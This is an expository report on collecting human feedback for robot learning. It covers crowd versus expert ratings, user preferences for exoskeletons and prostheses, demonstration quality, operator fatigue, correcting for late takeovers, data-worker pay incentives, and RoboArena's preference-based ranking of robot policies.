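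The crowd's and the surgeons' average scores had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. But a constant difference doesn't affect correlation, and the crowd scored every video higher than the surgeons did, by 3.7 points on average. With a pass mark of 15, the surgeons would have failed four of the 12 operators and the crowd none.

The crowd's generous scoring matters less for comparisons, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the order. The 12 videos make 66 pairs, and the crowd's averages put 59 of them in the same order as the surgeons' averages. In the other seven pairs, the surgeons' own averages were less than 2 points apart. The crowd could therefore stand in very well for surgeons in providing preference labels when one operator was clearly better, but it was uncertain whether it could when the two were close.

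Most later studies also found that crowd ratings of surgical skill correlate with experts' ratings. Powers, Boonjindasup and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Assessment of Surgeon Dissection of Renal Artery and Vein*, found a correlation of 0.82 on 14 clips of kidney surgery. *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skill* reports close agreement on basic exercises performed by 49 surgeons, and Ghani, in *Measuring to Improve*, found that crowds and surgeons agreed on the order of the weakest performers in prostate operations. The review *Crowdsourced assessment of surgical skills* (2022) covers 32 studies, most of which found moderate to very strong correlations, though six found a questionable correlation or none.

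Experts don't always agree with each other either. The specialists in Powers and colleagues' study had taken a training module, but their intraclass correlation was only 0.38, where 1 is perfect consistency. Six experts who rated surgical interns for another *Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills* study reached 0.55 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. The average of several experts' ratings is therefore a safer standard for judging a crowd than one expert's opinion.

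#### When the performances are close

Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023) report the strongest contrary result in *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*. They recruited 149 unpaid Danish volunteers (median age 65) and two surgeons who specialized in removing the prostate. Each volunteer rated ten five-minute clips of simulated surgery. The operators were five novices, five surgeons experienced in other robotic operations and five prostate specialists.

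Reliability between raters was 0.29 for the volunteers and 0.61 for the surgeons. The surgeons' scores separated novices from specialists, but the volunteers' scores did so on only one of the three parts of the operation. Volunteers said they would trust the operator to perform robotic surgery on them after watching 49% of the novices' clips and 52% of the specialists'.

More volunteers would not necessarily have solved this. Each clip had about 33 lay ratings. If the 0.29 describes a single rater, the Spearman-Brown formula for averaged ratings gives the mean of 33 a reliability of about 0.93. In that case, a second crowd of that size would have produced nearly the same scores, which would still have been a poor measure of skill. The volunteers may all have responded to something visible, such as the speed of the instruments, that doesn't distinguish a specialist from a novice.

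Two features of the experiment make the lay raters look worse. Olsen and colleagues had the surgeons discuss practice videos until they agreed on a standard, while the volunteers received only an explanation, so the comparison mixes expertise with training. With five operators in each group, a real but modest difference between specialists and novices could also easily have gone undetected, and the volunteers did score specialists slightly higher on all three parts.

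C-SATS, a company founded to sell this kind of assessment, had similar trouble. Three members of Holst's team later held shares in it. In *Evaluating the evaluators*, Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues (2025) sent the company 70 videos of gallbladder and hernia operations by 48 surgeons. On the gallbladder operation, trainees averaged 20.21 and practicing surgeons 20.25. Scores did rise with the number of operations a surgeon had performed, mainly among experienced surgeons. No independent experts scored the same videos, so the senior trainees may have been almost as good as the practicing surgeons. The company said its raters' reliability was above 0.9 but didn't disclose the data.

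Training a robot probably produces both easy and close comparisons. Early on, one rollout may drop the cup while the other doesn't, and almost anyone can label the pair. Later, both rollouts may succeed, with one grip only slightly safer than the other. Metcalf and colleagues' crowd labels also helped most in the early rounds. A laboratory could start with lay annotators and use its specialists for the close pairs, which would take far less of their time than labeling everything.

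### Trained raters and written rules

A company can also train its own raters and give them a scoring rule. Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, did this for a public dataset of rare driving situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A rater finds the moment when the car has to make a decision and writes down why. Software proposes up to about a dozen paths for the next five seconds, and the rater picks three, at least one of which has to be good.

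Every path starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. A path on which the vehicle reacts late and then brakes too hard scores 7. Raters may deduct more when several problems occur together.

A rule like this sets how much each fault counts, which removes a large source of ambiguity, but it also gives every rater the same bias if the weights are wrong. Applied literally, it gives a path with one near miss and no other fault a score of 8, which is above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for safe and feasible driving. Two raters could agree perfectly on that 8 because both were following a bad rule.

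Xu and colleagues give no figure for agreement and don't say how many people rated each scene, so we can't tell from the dataset how much the training helped. Raters could also see what other road users did next, which makes collisions easier to identify but may lead raters to mark down a decision that was reasonable when the car made it.

### People who wear the robot

The user of an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps a person walk, is also the annotator and judges the device by how it feels.

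Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, collected true preference labels this way. Eight people walked on a treadmill for 20 seconds with one pattern of assistance and 20 seconds with another, then chose between them. After 12 comparisons, or about nine minutes of assisted and unassisted walking, the program had identified a preferred pattern for each person. The patterns differed between people, and participants still preferred their own to an altered version. This test was fairly easy because the alteration changed the peak torque by 2 newton-meters, within a range of only 3.

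Such differences appear to reflect people's real tastes. The six users in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) split between two opposite walking styles, one more dynamic and one more statically stable, and each user's choices were consistent. A majority vote would have given some of them a gait they disliked.

In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) measured differences in taste separately from error. They had 24 people adjust an ankle exoskeleton without telling them what the controls did. Preferred peak torque ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-meters across participants, but typically varied by only 1.7 newton-meters when the same person repeated the task. Height and weight, which experts commonly use to set such devices, had no effect on what people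 preferred, according to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022).

Half of the participants were new to exoskeletons and half were knowledgeable. The knowledgeable users preferred more torque than the newcomers, who moved toward higher torque during the experiment. A newcomer's label can therefore be accurate at first but soon out of date. Familiarity can also distort a comparison. In *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, people rated the last walking pattern they tried as more comfortable than the first, whichever pattern it was. Researchers can limit this effect by randomizing the order and asking again after some practice.

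Measurements don't easily replace the wearer's judgment. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let 11 first-time users tune a hip exoskeleton, which took them 10.9 minutes on average. Walking with their chosen settings took 16.6% less energy than walking with the assistance turned off. But shifting the timing of the assistance by up to 8% of a stride made no significant difference to energy use, so a program that measured only energy would have had little basis for choosing a wearer's favorite timing over a nearby one.

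### How operator skill affects demonstrations

Expertise matters differently for demonstrations, because the person has to perform the task, not just recognize a good attempt. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), an early study often called robomimic, compared six learning methods on five simulated and three real tasks. It included the quality of human data in the comparison by using datasets from operators of different skill.

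A demonstration can complete the task and still be poor training data for a robot. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, first showed this in simulation with scripted demonstrations that all succeeded. When the path, angle of contact or timing varied between demonstrations, the robot's success rate fell by 70 percentage points on average.

They then tested 20 novices, who moved real objects by hand while a headset displayed a virtual gripper at their fingertips. Everyone practiced with 90 demonstrations, but only half saw guides for the path, grip and speed. Everyone then recorded 30 new demonstrations per task without guides. Robots that learned from the guided group had success rates 63 percentage points higher on simple block tasks and 55 points higher on a longer one. Two months later, without further training, the guided group still led by 24 points on avoiding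 an obstacle and 39 points on picking up fruit.

Sun and colleagues replayed every demonstration on the robot to confirm that it worked before using it, so a reviewer who marked only success or failure would have passed both groups' recordings. Practice alone wasn't enough, since the unguided group practiced just as much. The size of the benefit may depend on the small datasets and the single learning method, because a system with thousands of demonstrations might cope with more variation or even learn better from it.

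Whether a demonstration counts as skillful also depends on what the robot can perceive. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) defines quality as consistency between trials, measured by what the policy observes. In its mug-placing tests, demonstrations that novices recorded with one style of display gave the weakest results with one type of policy and the strongest with another. An operator might therefore look unskilled only because the laboratory trained the wrong type of policy on the recordings.

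A better interface can sometimes make up for a lack of skill. In *Hand2Robot* (2026), policies trained on lay users' demonstrations succeeded 86.7% of the time when people did the task with their own hands, 45.6% when they used a desktop controller called a SpaceMouse and 12.2% when they used a virtual-reality headset's controllers. Results with the controllers also varied much more from person to person. Only three people took part, but when untrained people record demonstrations, the choice of interface deserves attention before paying for training.

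Interventions vary between operators too. *I3L* (2026) describes three people with different experience who corrected a robot as it hung up mugs. In the first round, one was in control for 34.6% of the recorded behavior and the other two for about 16% each. By the third round, the cumulative shares had fallen to 19.9%, 11.8% and 14.7%. The first operator may have stepped in sooner or needed longer to fix each problem. A method that counts every takeover as a judgment of the robot should allow for differences between operators, or it will count one person's impatience as a fault in the policy.

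### When the user is the only expert, and when a specialist is needed

In *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists* (Shepherd and Rouse, 2020), seven people walked on a prosthetic foot with adjustable stiffness while prosthetists, the specialists who fit artificial limbs, watched from the side. After each short walk, the user and the prosthetists separately recorded whether the foot should be stiffer or softer.

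The users were far more consistent than the prosthetists. In Shepherd and Rouse's model, a typical user would ask for a softer foot about 96% of the time when it was 10% stiffer than they liked, while a typical prosthetist, judging by eye, would notice an equivalent departure from their own ideal only about 67% of the time. Users have information that observers lack. *Amputee perception of prosthetic ankle stiffness during locomotion* found that eight users could detect a 7.7% change in stiffness with 75% accuracy. The user is usually the only expert available on comfort, ease of use and whether a robot's help feels intrusive.

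But a consistent preference isn't necessarily a healthy one. The prosthetists preferred a foot that was 26% stiffer on average. A foot that is too soft can give too little support at the end of a step and make the thigh muscles work harder, and a poor match may contribute to back pain or bone loss over the years. A few minutes of walking can't reveal those long-term effects. *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness* notes that researchers don't yet know whether users tend to prefer settings that are good for them in the long term. The prosthetists may have chosen a stiffer foot to prevent later problems, or just out of habit.

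The owner of a household robot can say whether the shirts are folded properly and whether the robot gets in the way, while an engineer with a force sensor can detect whether it is straining a cupboard hinge or wearing out its own gears. The laboratory should ask each of them only about what they can perceive. It should also treat serious dangers as fixed limits, because if a reward model adds all the feedback together, a hundred votes for speed could outweigh one warning about a cracked gas pipe.

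When Shepherd and Rouse let a user and a prosthetist discuss and choose a stiffness together, neither side's preference consistently prevailed. One prosthetist left most of the decisions to the user because the changes were too small to see. In another pair, a user whose choices had been very consistent when made alone moved a long way toward the prosthetist's choice, later explaining that the prosthetist might know what was best in the long term.

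## What does fatigue do to operators and to their labels?

An annotator who compares rollouts carefully in the morning may give worse answers by the afternoon. Attention falls during monotonous watching, and repeated movements make arms, wrists and necks sore. Headsets make some people feel sick because they see motion that their bodies don't feel. Annotators' standards can also drift as they see more examples, which is easy to mistake for fatigue but happens to people who are wide awake too.

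The table lists the signs that a laboratory might expect to find in its data.

| Cause | In preference labels | In demonstrations and interventions | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling attention | Slower answers, more ties, different answers when a pair comes up again | Late takeovers | Pairs that are harder to tell apart |
| Muscle strain | Very little | Jerkier movement, pauses, dropped objects | A faulty controller or a slow network |
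| Motion sickness | None on an ordinary screen | Short sessions, abandoned attempts, resignations | A badly placed camera |
| Drifting standards | Reversed answers, mostly in one direction | Takeovers for faults that the operator used to tolerate | A robot that has improved |

Speed is an especially poor guide, since people also answer faster as they get better at the job.

Comparisons cancel out a general change in strictness, as they did with the crowd's generous ratings of surgeons, but not a change in priorities, like that of the participant who stopped worrying about knocked-over cans.

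### A tool for keeping annotators consistent

Lyu and colleagues built FARPLS, a display that highlights unusual features of each rollout, partly because the people they interviewed had trouble staying focused. One called the labeling "incredibly tedious", and many kept asking how many pairs were left. FARPLS starts with pairs that differ in obvious ways, so that annotators can settle on criteria early. After about every ten new pairs, it repeats an old one. It praises the annotator if the two answers match, and otherwise suggests taking a break and paying more attention.

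The 42 people in the FARPLS test were 23 years old on average and mostly unfamiliar with robotics. Half used FARPLS, and the other half, the control group, used an ordinary display. Each person judged 115 pairs, ten of which were repeats. The control group saw the repeats without FARPLS's messages.

FARPLS users gave the same answer to 89% of repeated pairs, compared with 79% in the control group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.005). They took an average of 31 minutes, compared with 22.5 for the control group. They also found the work less boring, rating their boredom 4.2 out of 7, compared with 5.0. The two groups did not differ significantly in mental effort, in how easy they found the task or in how much they worried about missing details.

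The groups' confidence didn't differ significantly either, although one group was clearly less consistent. Annotators may therefore be poor at noticing when their answers are getting worse, so asking them whether they need a break may not be enough.

If slips are independent and nobody calls a tie, those matching rates imply that people slipped on about 12% of answers with the ordinary display and 6% with FARPLS. Each answer then carries 0.47 bits with the ordinary display and 0.68 with FARPLS, or 44% more, by the measure of information used earlier. But each answer took 39% longer with FARPLS, so an hour of labeling yields about as much information either way. FARPLS is best suited to a laboratory with few rollouts and plenty of annotator time.

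The study can't show that FARPLS prevents fatigue. Lyu and colleagues tested all its features together, and the better display or the order of the pairs might explain the whole gain. They report one consistency score per person, not how consistency changed during the session, and a half-hour session is much shorter than a working day. They also didn't collect enough labels to train a reward model, so it is unclear whether a robot would have learned more from the FARPLS labels.

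In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), annotators look at a scene and choose which of several actions a robot should take. Everyone sees the same 20 scenarios twice, and the researchers give more weight to the answers of people who are more consistent. This helps to separate carelessness from unusual taste. But a single weight per person doesn't show whether an annotator is always slightly careless or works well in the morning and badly in the afternoon.

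Software could also send work to the least tired annotators. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that accounts for annotators' mood and fatigue. It raises a person's fatigue level by one for every 20 additional labels. That rate is assumed rather than measured, so a laboratory shouldn't use it to set working hours.

### Why a late takeover mislabels what came before

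Some earlier methods of learning from takeovers treated the last few moments before each takeover as bad and everything else as good, which works if people react immediately.

Suppose a self-driving car starts to drift at step 5, and its supervisor takes over at step 35, just before it hits a tree. A method that labels only the five steps before the takeover as bad will treat the original drift as good driving. Going back 30 steps catches the drift, but also labels any sensible driving in between as bad. Zhu and colleagues tried both methods, and both performed poorly. The late correction is also a less useful demonstration, because it shows the car how to avoid the tree but doesn't show it how to stay on the road.

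Their solution is to ask the supervisor how late each takeover was. Level 1 means the robot had made only a minor mistake, level 2 that it would have crashed within ten steps, level 3 that it needed rescuing immediately, and level 4 that the rescue came too late. The supervisor can rate the takeovers after all the driving is over.

Software then ranks a stretch of driving that led to a takeover as worse than one that didn't, but only if the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the stretch that led to the takeover. Driving that made a tolerant supervisor step in must have been worse than anything a stricter supervisor let pass. If the supervisor was stricter during the stretch that led to the takeover, the software can't rank the two, because an inattentive supervisor may have let serious mistakes pass in the other.

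The Bradley-Terry formula turns these rankings into a cost for each action, and the policy learns both to imitate the supervisor and to avoid high-cost actions. Zhu and colleagues also added random errors to the supervisor's own actions and trained the cost model to recognize how large the errors were. Without this step, 99% of the highway runs failed.

The table gives the share of simulated drives that ended in a collision, off the road or on the wrong side of it.

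| Simulated task | Takeovers, corrected for delay | Takeovers, imitation only | Takeovers plus preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 34% | 85% | 83% |
| Roundabout | 24% | 36% | 32% |
| Intersection | 40% | 45% | 46% |

The method in the last column used at least as many preference labels as there were takeovers, between 800 and 2,200 per task. Asking people how late a takeover was therefore seems to have been a better use of their time in these driving tasks than asking them to compare pairs. The benefit was much smaller at the intersection, where the car completed the turn about half the time with every method.

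A further test isolated the cost of delay. Zhu and colleagues used a programmed supervisor for a simulated humanoid and gave an imitation method equal amounts of data with short, medium and long delays. The humanoid's reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,343 with long ones, a loss of 20%. Correcting for the delay brought it back up to 3,863. (Most of these scores have a standard deviation of about 300, so the size of the recovery is uncertain.)

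Zhu and colleagues asked their human supervisors to tolerate larger mistakes as the policy improved, but people also reacted late without being asked to. Some had missed the mistake, while others had seen it and waited to find out whether the car would recover. These experiments didn't test fatigue, but they suggest that a well-rested operator who trusts the robot may react as late as a tired one.

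The method also depends on people knowing how late they stepped in. When the researchers used the delay they had asked for instead of the supervisors' answers, highway failures rose from 34% to 58%. A supervisor who was looking at a phone may not know when the trouble started. The store-robot operators in Manila, who rarely have to step in, would be good people to test this on.

### Headsets, sore arms and jerky robots

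The robot maker AgiBot timed how long people could use different displays before they reported discomfort. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) gives averages of 62 minutes for an ordinary screen, 63 for a 3D screen and 19 for a virtual-reality headset. The gap between the headset and the ordinary screen is about four standard deviations.

The headset average is probably too high. AgiBot ran nine sessions with each display but excluded two headset sessions as outliers, in which people felt uncomfortable after 3 and 8 minutes. Employers most need to know about the people who feel sick fastest, and including those two sessions lowers the average to about 16 minutes.

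Headset shifts often last much longer than that. In TMTPost's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (2026), a set of interviews with Chinese data workers, a 26-year-old operator in Beijing describes steering robots through a headset for 45 minutes at a time, with 15-minute breaks. Song Yu, who runs a collection team in Jiangsu province, says some people can't bear the headset for an hour while others wear it all day, and that several have left because of dizziness. The experienced operators who remain may therefore be a poor guide to how a new one will feel.

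Annotators can usually work on an ordinary screen, so headset sickness and muscle strain mainly affect operators who give demonstrations or intervene. Fernando Flores, who can spend an eight-hour day at Encord pouring coffee by robot, told the Miami Herald that "The repetitiveness, it can cause some discomfort." A 22-year-old in Shanxi province who recorded housework with a gripper in each hand told TMTPost that he often had to fold a garment more than ten times, that his shoulders, wrists and neck ached by evening, and that he quit after a month. These are individual accounts, and neither includes a measurement of how the recordings changed during the day.

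Such a measurement would be fairly easy to make. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, score each demonstration on how jerky the movement is, how much of the time the robot stands still, how often the gripper opens and closes, and how often the commands come close to their limits. They use the scores to help novices improve, but a company could plot the same scores against hours worked. *Performance metrics outperform physiological indicators in robotic teleoperation workload assessment* supports this approach, as its title suggests, so an employer may be able to tell when the work is becoming too much without monitoring operators' bodies.

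If tired operators do move less efficiently, robots will probably learn to do the same. AgiBot trained policies on block-moving demonstrations, up to 80% of which contained pauses and detours. The policies reproduced about 90% of the extra distance and 45% of the extra jerkiness, and the robot took 29% longer to finish. The Beijing operator noticed that she sometimes closes the gripper on nothing without thinking, and that the trained robot's gripper twitches too.

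### How quickly does performance fall?

Some of the better evidence on long sessions at robot controls comes from surgeons. *Cognitive ergonomics and robotic surgery* cites an experiment in which 15 surgeons did exercises on a robotic simulator. Their performance was significantly worse after two hours and kept declining until they stopped.

The wider evidence is mixed. The review *Impact of fatigue in surgeons on performance and patient outcome* found that fatigue harmed performance in almost half of the simulator studies and worsened patients' outcomes in a third of the studies of real operations. Studies that measured both thinking and hand skills found a larger decline in thinking. A tired surgeon can still tie a good knot because the movement is largely automatic, but difficult decisions need attention.

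If the same holds for robots, an operator's judgment may decline before the demonstrations look worse. That would be a problem for someone like Flores, who steers the robot and also decides which recordings to keep.

Fatigue may also build up unevenly. *Effects of Fatigue Based on Electroencephalography Signal during Laparoscopic Surgical Simulation* followed people through 20 attempts at keyhole surgery on a simulator. Their fatigue score rose slowly, leveled off and then jumped by 63% between the 13th and 14th attempts. The timing of such a jump surely depends on the task, but a company that compares only the first hour with the second could miss a sudden drop in performance in the fourth.

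For annotation, the most detailed measurements come from text. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

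Fatigue probably doesn't explain this, although it seems to fit well. The students worked through the early batches within days and spread the last one over a month, during a busy part of the academic year. When all three labeled a tweet within a minute of each other, kappa was 0.98. When they labeled it more than a day apart, it was 0.65. Abdulmumin and colleagues see the timing as the best predictor of agreement. Students who worked at the same time may also have been sitting together and talking, which would have raised agreement without improving the labels.

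In later batches, the students also repeated the same label in longer runs, which could mean that they had stopped thinking. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. But if the tweets came in random order, the final mix of labels would produce an average run of about 1.6 by chance, so even the later runs would be only slightly longer than expected. Labeling speed had no clear connection with agreement. The students more than doubled their pace, but most of that increase came before agreement fell.

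### What each remedy encourages people to do

Breaks are the obvious remedy for fatigue, but paid breaks raise the cost of labeling. In the earlier worked example, a paid 15-minute break in every hour would raise the cost of judging 100 pairs from $75 to $100. To keep the cost per usable label at $1.56, the share of accepted labels would have to rise from 80% to 96%. Even with a smaller rise, breaks could be worthwhile if they made the accepted labels more accurate.

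Workers may not take the breaks they need if their pay depends on output. A reporter who tried out for a recording job in Beijing describes the problem in TMTPost's *我每天做8小时家务，给机器人当燃料* (2026). The day shift paid 200 yuan, plus 50 for recording five valid hours (18,000 seconds) in an eight-hour shift. Taking off and refitting the equipment took at least 15 minutes, so one trip to the toilet took up nearly half an hour for the recorder and a partner. Skilled recorders produced four to five valid hours a day, so for many of them a single break would have determined whether they got the bonus.

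Better equipment can remove breaks by accident. A recorder in Guangzhou told TMTPost that his headset's battery used to run out every two hours, which gave him a rest. After his employer supplied external batteries, he could work for more than four hours without stopping.

Rotating people between tasks would rest different muscles and relieve boredom, but it would also interrupt their practice. Six of AgiBot's operators became 2 to 4.5 times as productive over five to seven weeks of continuous work, so managers would have a reason to keep their fastest people on the same task. Having operators judge rollouts for part of the day avoids some of this lost practice, but they would need to judge other people's rollouts because they might be too lenient with their own.

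Repeating some pairs adds little work, about 9% of the answers in the FARPLS study. But if pay depends on matching earlier answers, annotators will try to recognize the repeats and give the same answers again. Someone who realizes an early answer was wrong then loses money by correcting it. It would be better to use repeats to decide when to end a session, without docking anyone's pay.

Shorter clips require less concentration, but they can separate a mistake from its consequences. A two-second clip from the middle of Cao and colleagues' airplane video might show the robot holding a drill but not the dropped screw. Paying by the clip would also reward people for clicking quickly.

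Paying only for accepted items encourages people to satisfy the reviewer, who may miss errors. The recorder in Shanxi saw colleagues' sloppy movements pass inspection. In preference labeling, the reviewer might accept whichever answer most annotators gave. An annotator who spots a collision that the others missed would then earn more by ignoring it. An hourly wage avoids that problem, but it pays inattentive annotators as much as careful ones.

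Immediate feedback may help operators without changing their pay. Narayanan and colleagues' software gives an operator feedback after each attempt on what went wrong and what to change. In a pilot with three novices, the one who received this feedback improved faster, but one person's progress is very weak evidence. Operators might also learn smooth, slow movements that earn good feedback but don't suit the task.

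Some Chinese data companies run night shifts, which add lost sleep to the other problems. *Effects of caffeine and blue-enriched light on spare visual attention*, a study of simulated space-robot control, cites a companion experiment in which caffeine and blue-enriched light reduced the damage to short-term memory and reaction time. Neither would relieve a sore shoulder, and both could encourage an employer to extend a shift when it should end.

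### The experiment that would settle it

No published study appears to link annotators' hours worked to the quality of their robot preference labels, though such a study would not be difficult to run.

A laboratory could hire 40 annotators at a flat hourly wage and give them a day of practice, so that learning doesn't hide fatigue. Each would then compare pairs of stored rollouts for four hours on two separate days, once with regular breaks and once without, in random order. The pairs would be shuffled so that the last hour is no harder on average than the first. Some pairs would have a known answer, for example because force sensors recorded a collision that is easy to miss on video.

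Some of the repeated pairs should appear twice in the first hour, some twice in the last hour, and some once in each, with the left and right videos swapped to make them harder to remember. If annotators slip on 6% of answers when fresh and 12% when tired, their answers should match 89% of the time within the first hour, 79% within the last hour and 83% between the two. If the match between the first and last hours is well below 83%, the annotators' standards have probably drifted as well.

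The laboratory would need about 730 repeated pairs from the first hour and as many from the last to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in consistency from 89% to 84%. That is roughly 19 pairs per person from each of those hours. It should collect somewhat more, because answers from the same person aren't independent. At $15 an hour, the two days of judging would cost $4,800.

The laboratory should then train one reward model on labels from the first hour and another on the same number of labels from the last, and test both on pairs that rested experts have checked. If the two models do equally well, the extra mistakes matter little and the only reason for breaks is the annotators' comfort. If the model trained on last-hour labels does worse, the laboratory can calculate how many of those labels it takes to match one first-hour label, and whether the fourth hour is worth paying for.

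## What have shared and crowdsourced efforts achieved?

Laboratories can also share the work of collecting feedback. Chatbot developers do this easily because volunteers need only a browser. On the website Chatbot Arena, a volunteer types a question, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and clicks on the better one.

Someone who wants to compare robots needs a robot, remote access to someone else's, or recorded video. Robots are expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an essay by a former organizer of a household-robot contest at Meta, argues that even the contest's $25,000 robot was probably too expensive for wide use. About 60 teams entered, but the organizers tested only three of them in the real world, and only briefly. With remote access, contributors don't have to buy a robot, but somebody usually has to stay near it to reset the scene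 and stop it if something goes wrong. Video is the cheapest option, but annotators can't choose the task or see anything the cameras missed.

### Demonstrations from many people

The best-known early projects collected demonstrations, not preference labels. In *RoboTurk* (2018), Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues at Stanford University had remote workers steer simulated robot arms by moving an iPhone while watching the arm in a web browser. About six people could work at once, so 22 hours of use produced 137.5 hours of recordings, including over 2,200 successful demonstrations. In a 2019 follow-up, 54 people steered real arms remotely and recorded 111 hours in a week, or about two hours each.

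DROID, a dataset that Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues published in 2024, instead used the same type of robot in matching set-ups at 13 institutions. Over 12 months, 50 people in North America, Asia and Europe steered the arms with virtual-reality controllers and recorded 76,000 demonstrations, or 350 hours, in 564 scenes. Neither project asked its contributors which of two attempts was better.

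A newer project, AXIS, lets people steer robots through a browser without any equipment of their own. According to the newsletter *5,000 Hours of Touch, and Four Ways to Get It*, it has gathered more than 50,000 recordings on 207 tasks. These are again all demonstrations.

DROID also left universities with a standard robot set-up. Each one has a Franka Panda arm with a two-fingered gripper, several cameras and a mobile table of adjustable height. A policy trained on DROID data can often work on any of these set-ups without further training, so researchers can test the same policy in many laboratories.

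### How RoboArena collects preferences

RoboArena applies Chatbot Arena's method to these robots. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, describe 612 comparisons of seven policies by evaluators at seven universities. Each comparison has four steps:

1. The evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and sends only their network addresses, so the evaluator doesn't know which policies they are.
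2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction, such as putting a roll of tape in a drawer.
3. The robot attempts the task with one policy. The evaluator puts everything back as closely as possible, and the robot tries again with the other.
4. The evaluator gives each rollout a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better policy and explains the choice in ordinary language.

Evaluators choose their own tasks and decide for themselves what "better" means. The tasks ranged from stirring a pan to unplugging things. One evaluator told the robot to do nothing, but it moved.

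The policies run on remote servers that their owners provide, so an evaluator needs only the robot and an ordinary computer, and a company can enter a policy without handing it over. Before a new policy joins the pool, a trained evaluator tries it on a few tasks, ready to step in if it might damage the robot.

Letting evaluators choose the tasks addresses a common weakness of robot tests. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers routinely treat a benchmark score as evidence of general ability, although it measures success in one fixed set-up.

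### From comparisons to a ranking

The Bradley-Terry model can turn the evaluators' choices into a ranking, but it assumes that every comparison takes place under the same conditions. If both policies find a task trivial, the result reveals little about which is better overall. A policy may also be good with towels and bad with drawers. Atreya and colleagues therefore add the difficulty of the task to the model:

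P(A preferred to B) = Σ_t ν_t × σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τ_t) × [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,t − τ_t)]

Here t is a group of similar tasks and ν_t is the share of comparisons in it. θ is a policy's general ability, ψ is its extra strength or weakness on that group, and τ is the group's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns the result into a chance of success.

In effect, a policy wins when it would have solved the task and the other would have failed. Suppose policy A succeeds 90% of the time on a group of tasks and policy B 60%. A wins outright in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of comparisons and B in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. In the rest, both succeed or both fail. (A fuller version of the model includes ties.)

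The software infers which tasks are hard from the comparisons. It starts with 60 empty groups. It then estimates which group each comparison probably belongs to, adjusts the abilities and difficulties to fit, and repeats both steps. It fits more than 500 numbers to 612 answers, although a penalty on large values limits how much most of them can change.

To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task and scored their progress, bringing the total to 4,284 rollouts. Atreya and colleagues ranked the policies by average score and used this as the reference ranking. The table shows how closely several less exhaustive methods matched it. The last column shows the average size of each policy's worst ordering mistake. The size of a mistake is the true performance gap between the two policies placed in the wrong order.

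| Method | Correlation with the reference | Average worst mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional test: 17 fixed tasks, 44 rollouts per policy | 0.69 | 13% |
| RoboArena preferences, chess-style Elo ratings | 0.90 | 5.7% |
| RoboArena preferences, ordinary Bradley-Terry | 0.97 | 2.7% |
| RoboArena preferences, with task difficulty | 0.98 | 1.8% |
| RoboArena progress scores, simple average | 0.98 | 1.1% |

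The variety of tasks seems to have mattered much more than the new formula, since the ordinary Bradley-Terry model already reached 0.97.

However, the test favors RoboArena. The reference uses RoboArena's own tasks and scenes, and two-sevenths of its rollouts are ones that evaluators had already compared. It also consists of progress scores, which may be why simply averaging those scores works so well. The test also covers only seven policies. If they were a random sample, a correlation of 0.69 would be compatible with a true value from −0.13 to 0.95.

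Atreya and colleagues report that the ranking was already good after about 100 comparisons, or roughly 29 rollouts per policy. But *AnyRank* (2026), which reuses the project's open data, found that 20 rollouts per policy predicted the overall results well only when the sample included one policy that was far worse than the rest. They predicted the order of the other six poorly. A hundred comparisons may therefore be enough to identify a bad policy but too few to tell good ones apart.

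### What a preference adds to a score

In 11% of RoboArena's comparisons (about 67), the evaluator's preference did not agree with the progress scores. The evaluator either gave both rollouts the same score but preferred one, or preferred the rollout with the lower score. Atreya and colleagues don't say how common each case was.

In one comparison, both policies closed a drawer most of the way. One went straight to the drawer and kept pushing until it had finished, while the other moved toward some plastic food halfway through, then came back. The two rollouts would get the same success mark or progress score, but the evaluator preferred the direct one. In another comparison, both policies almost solved the task, but one moved decisively while the other reached that point by chance after several attempts. That difference matters for predicting what the robot will do next time.

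Preferences can also show which of two failed attempts was better. In one comparison, both policies failed to cover a screwdriver with a cloth, and the evaluator preferred the one that at least put the cloth near a banana, another object in the scene. If most attempts fail, as they often do early in training, success-or-failure labels alone would give a reward model almost nothing to learn from.

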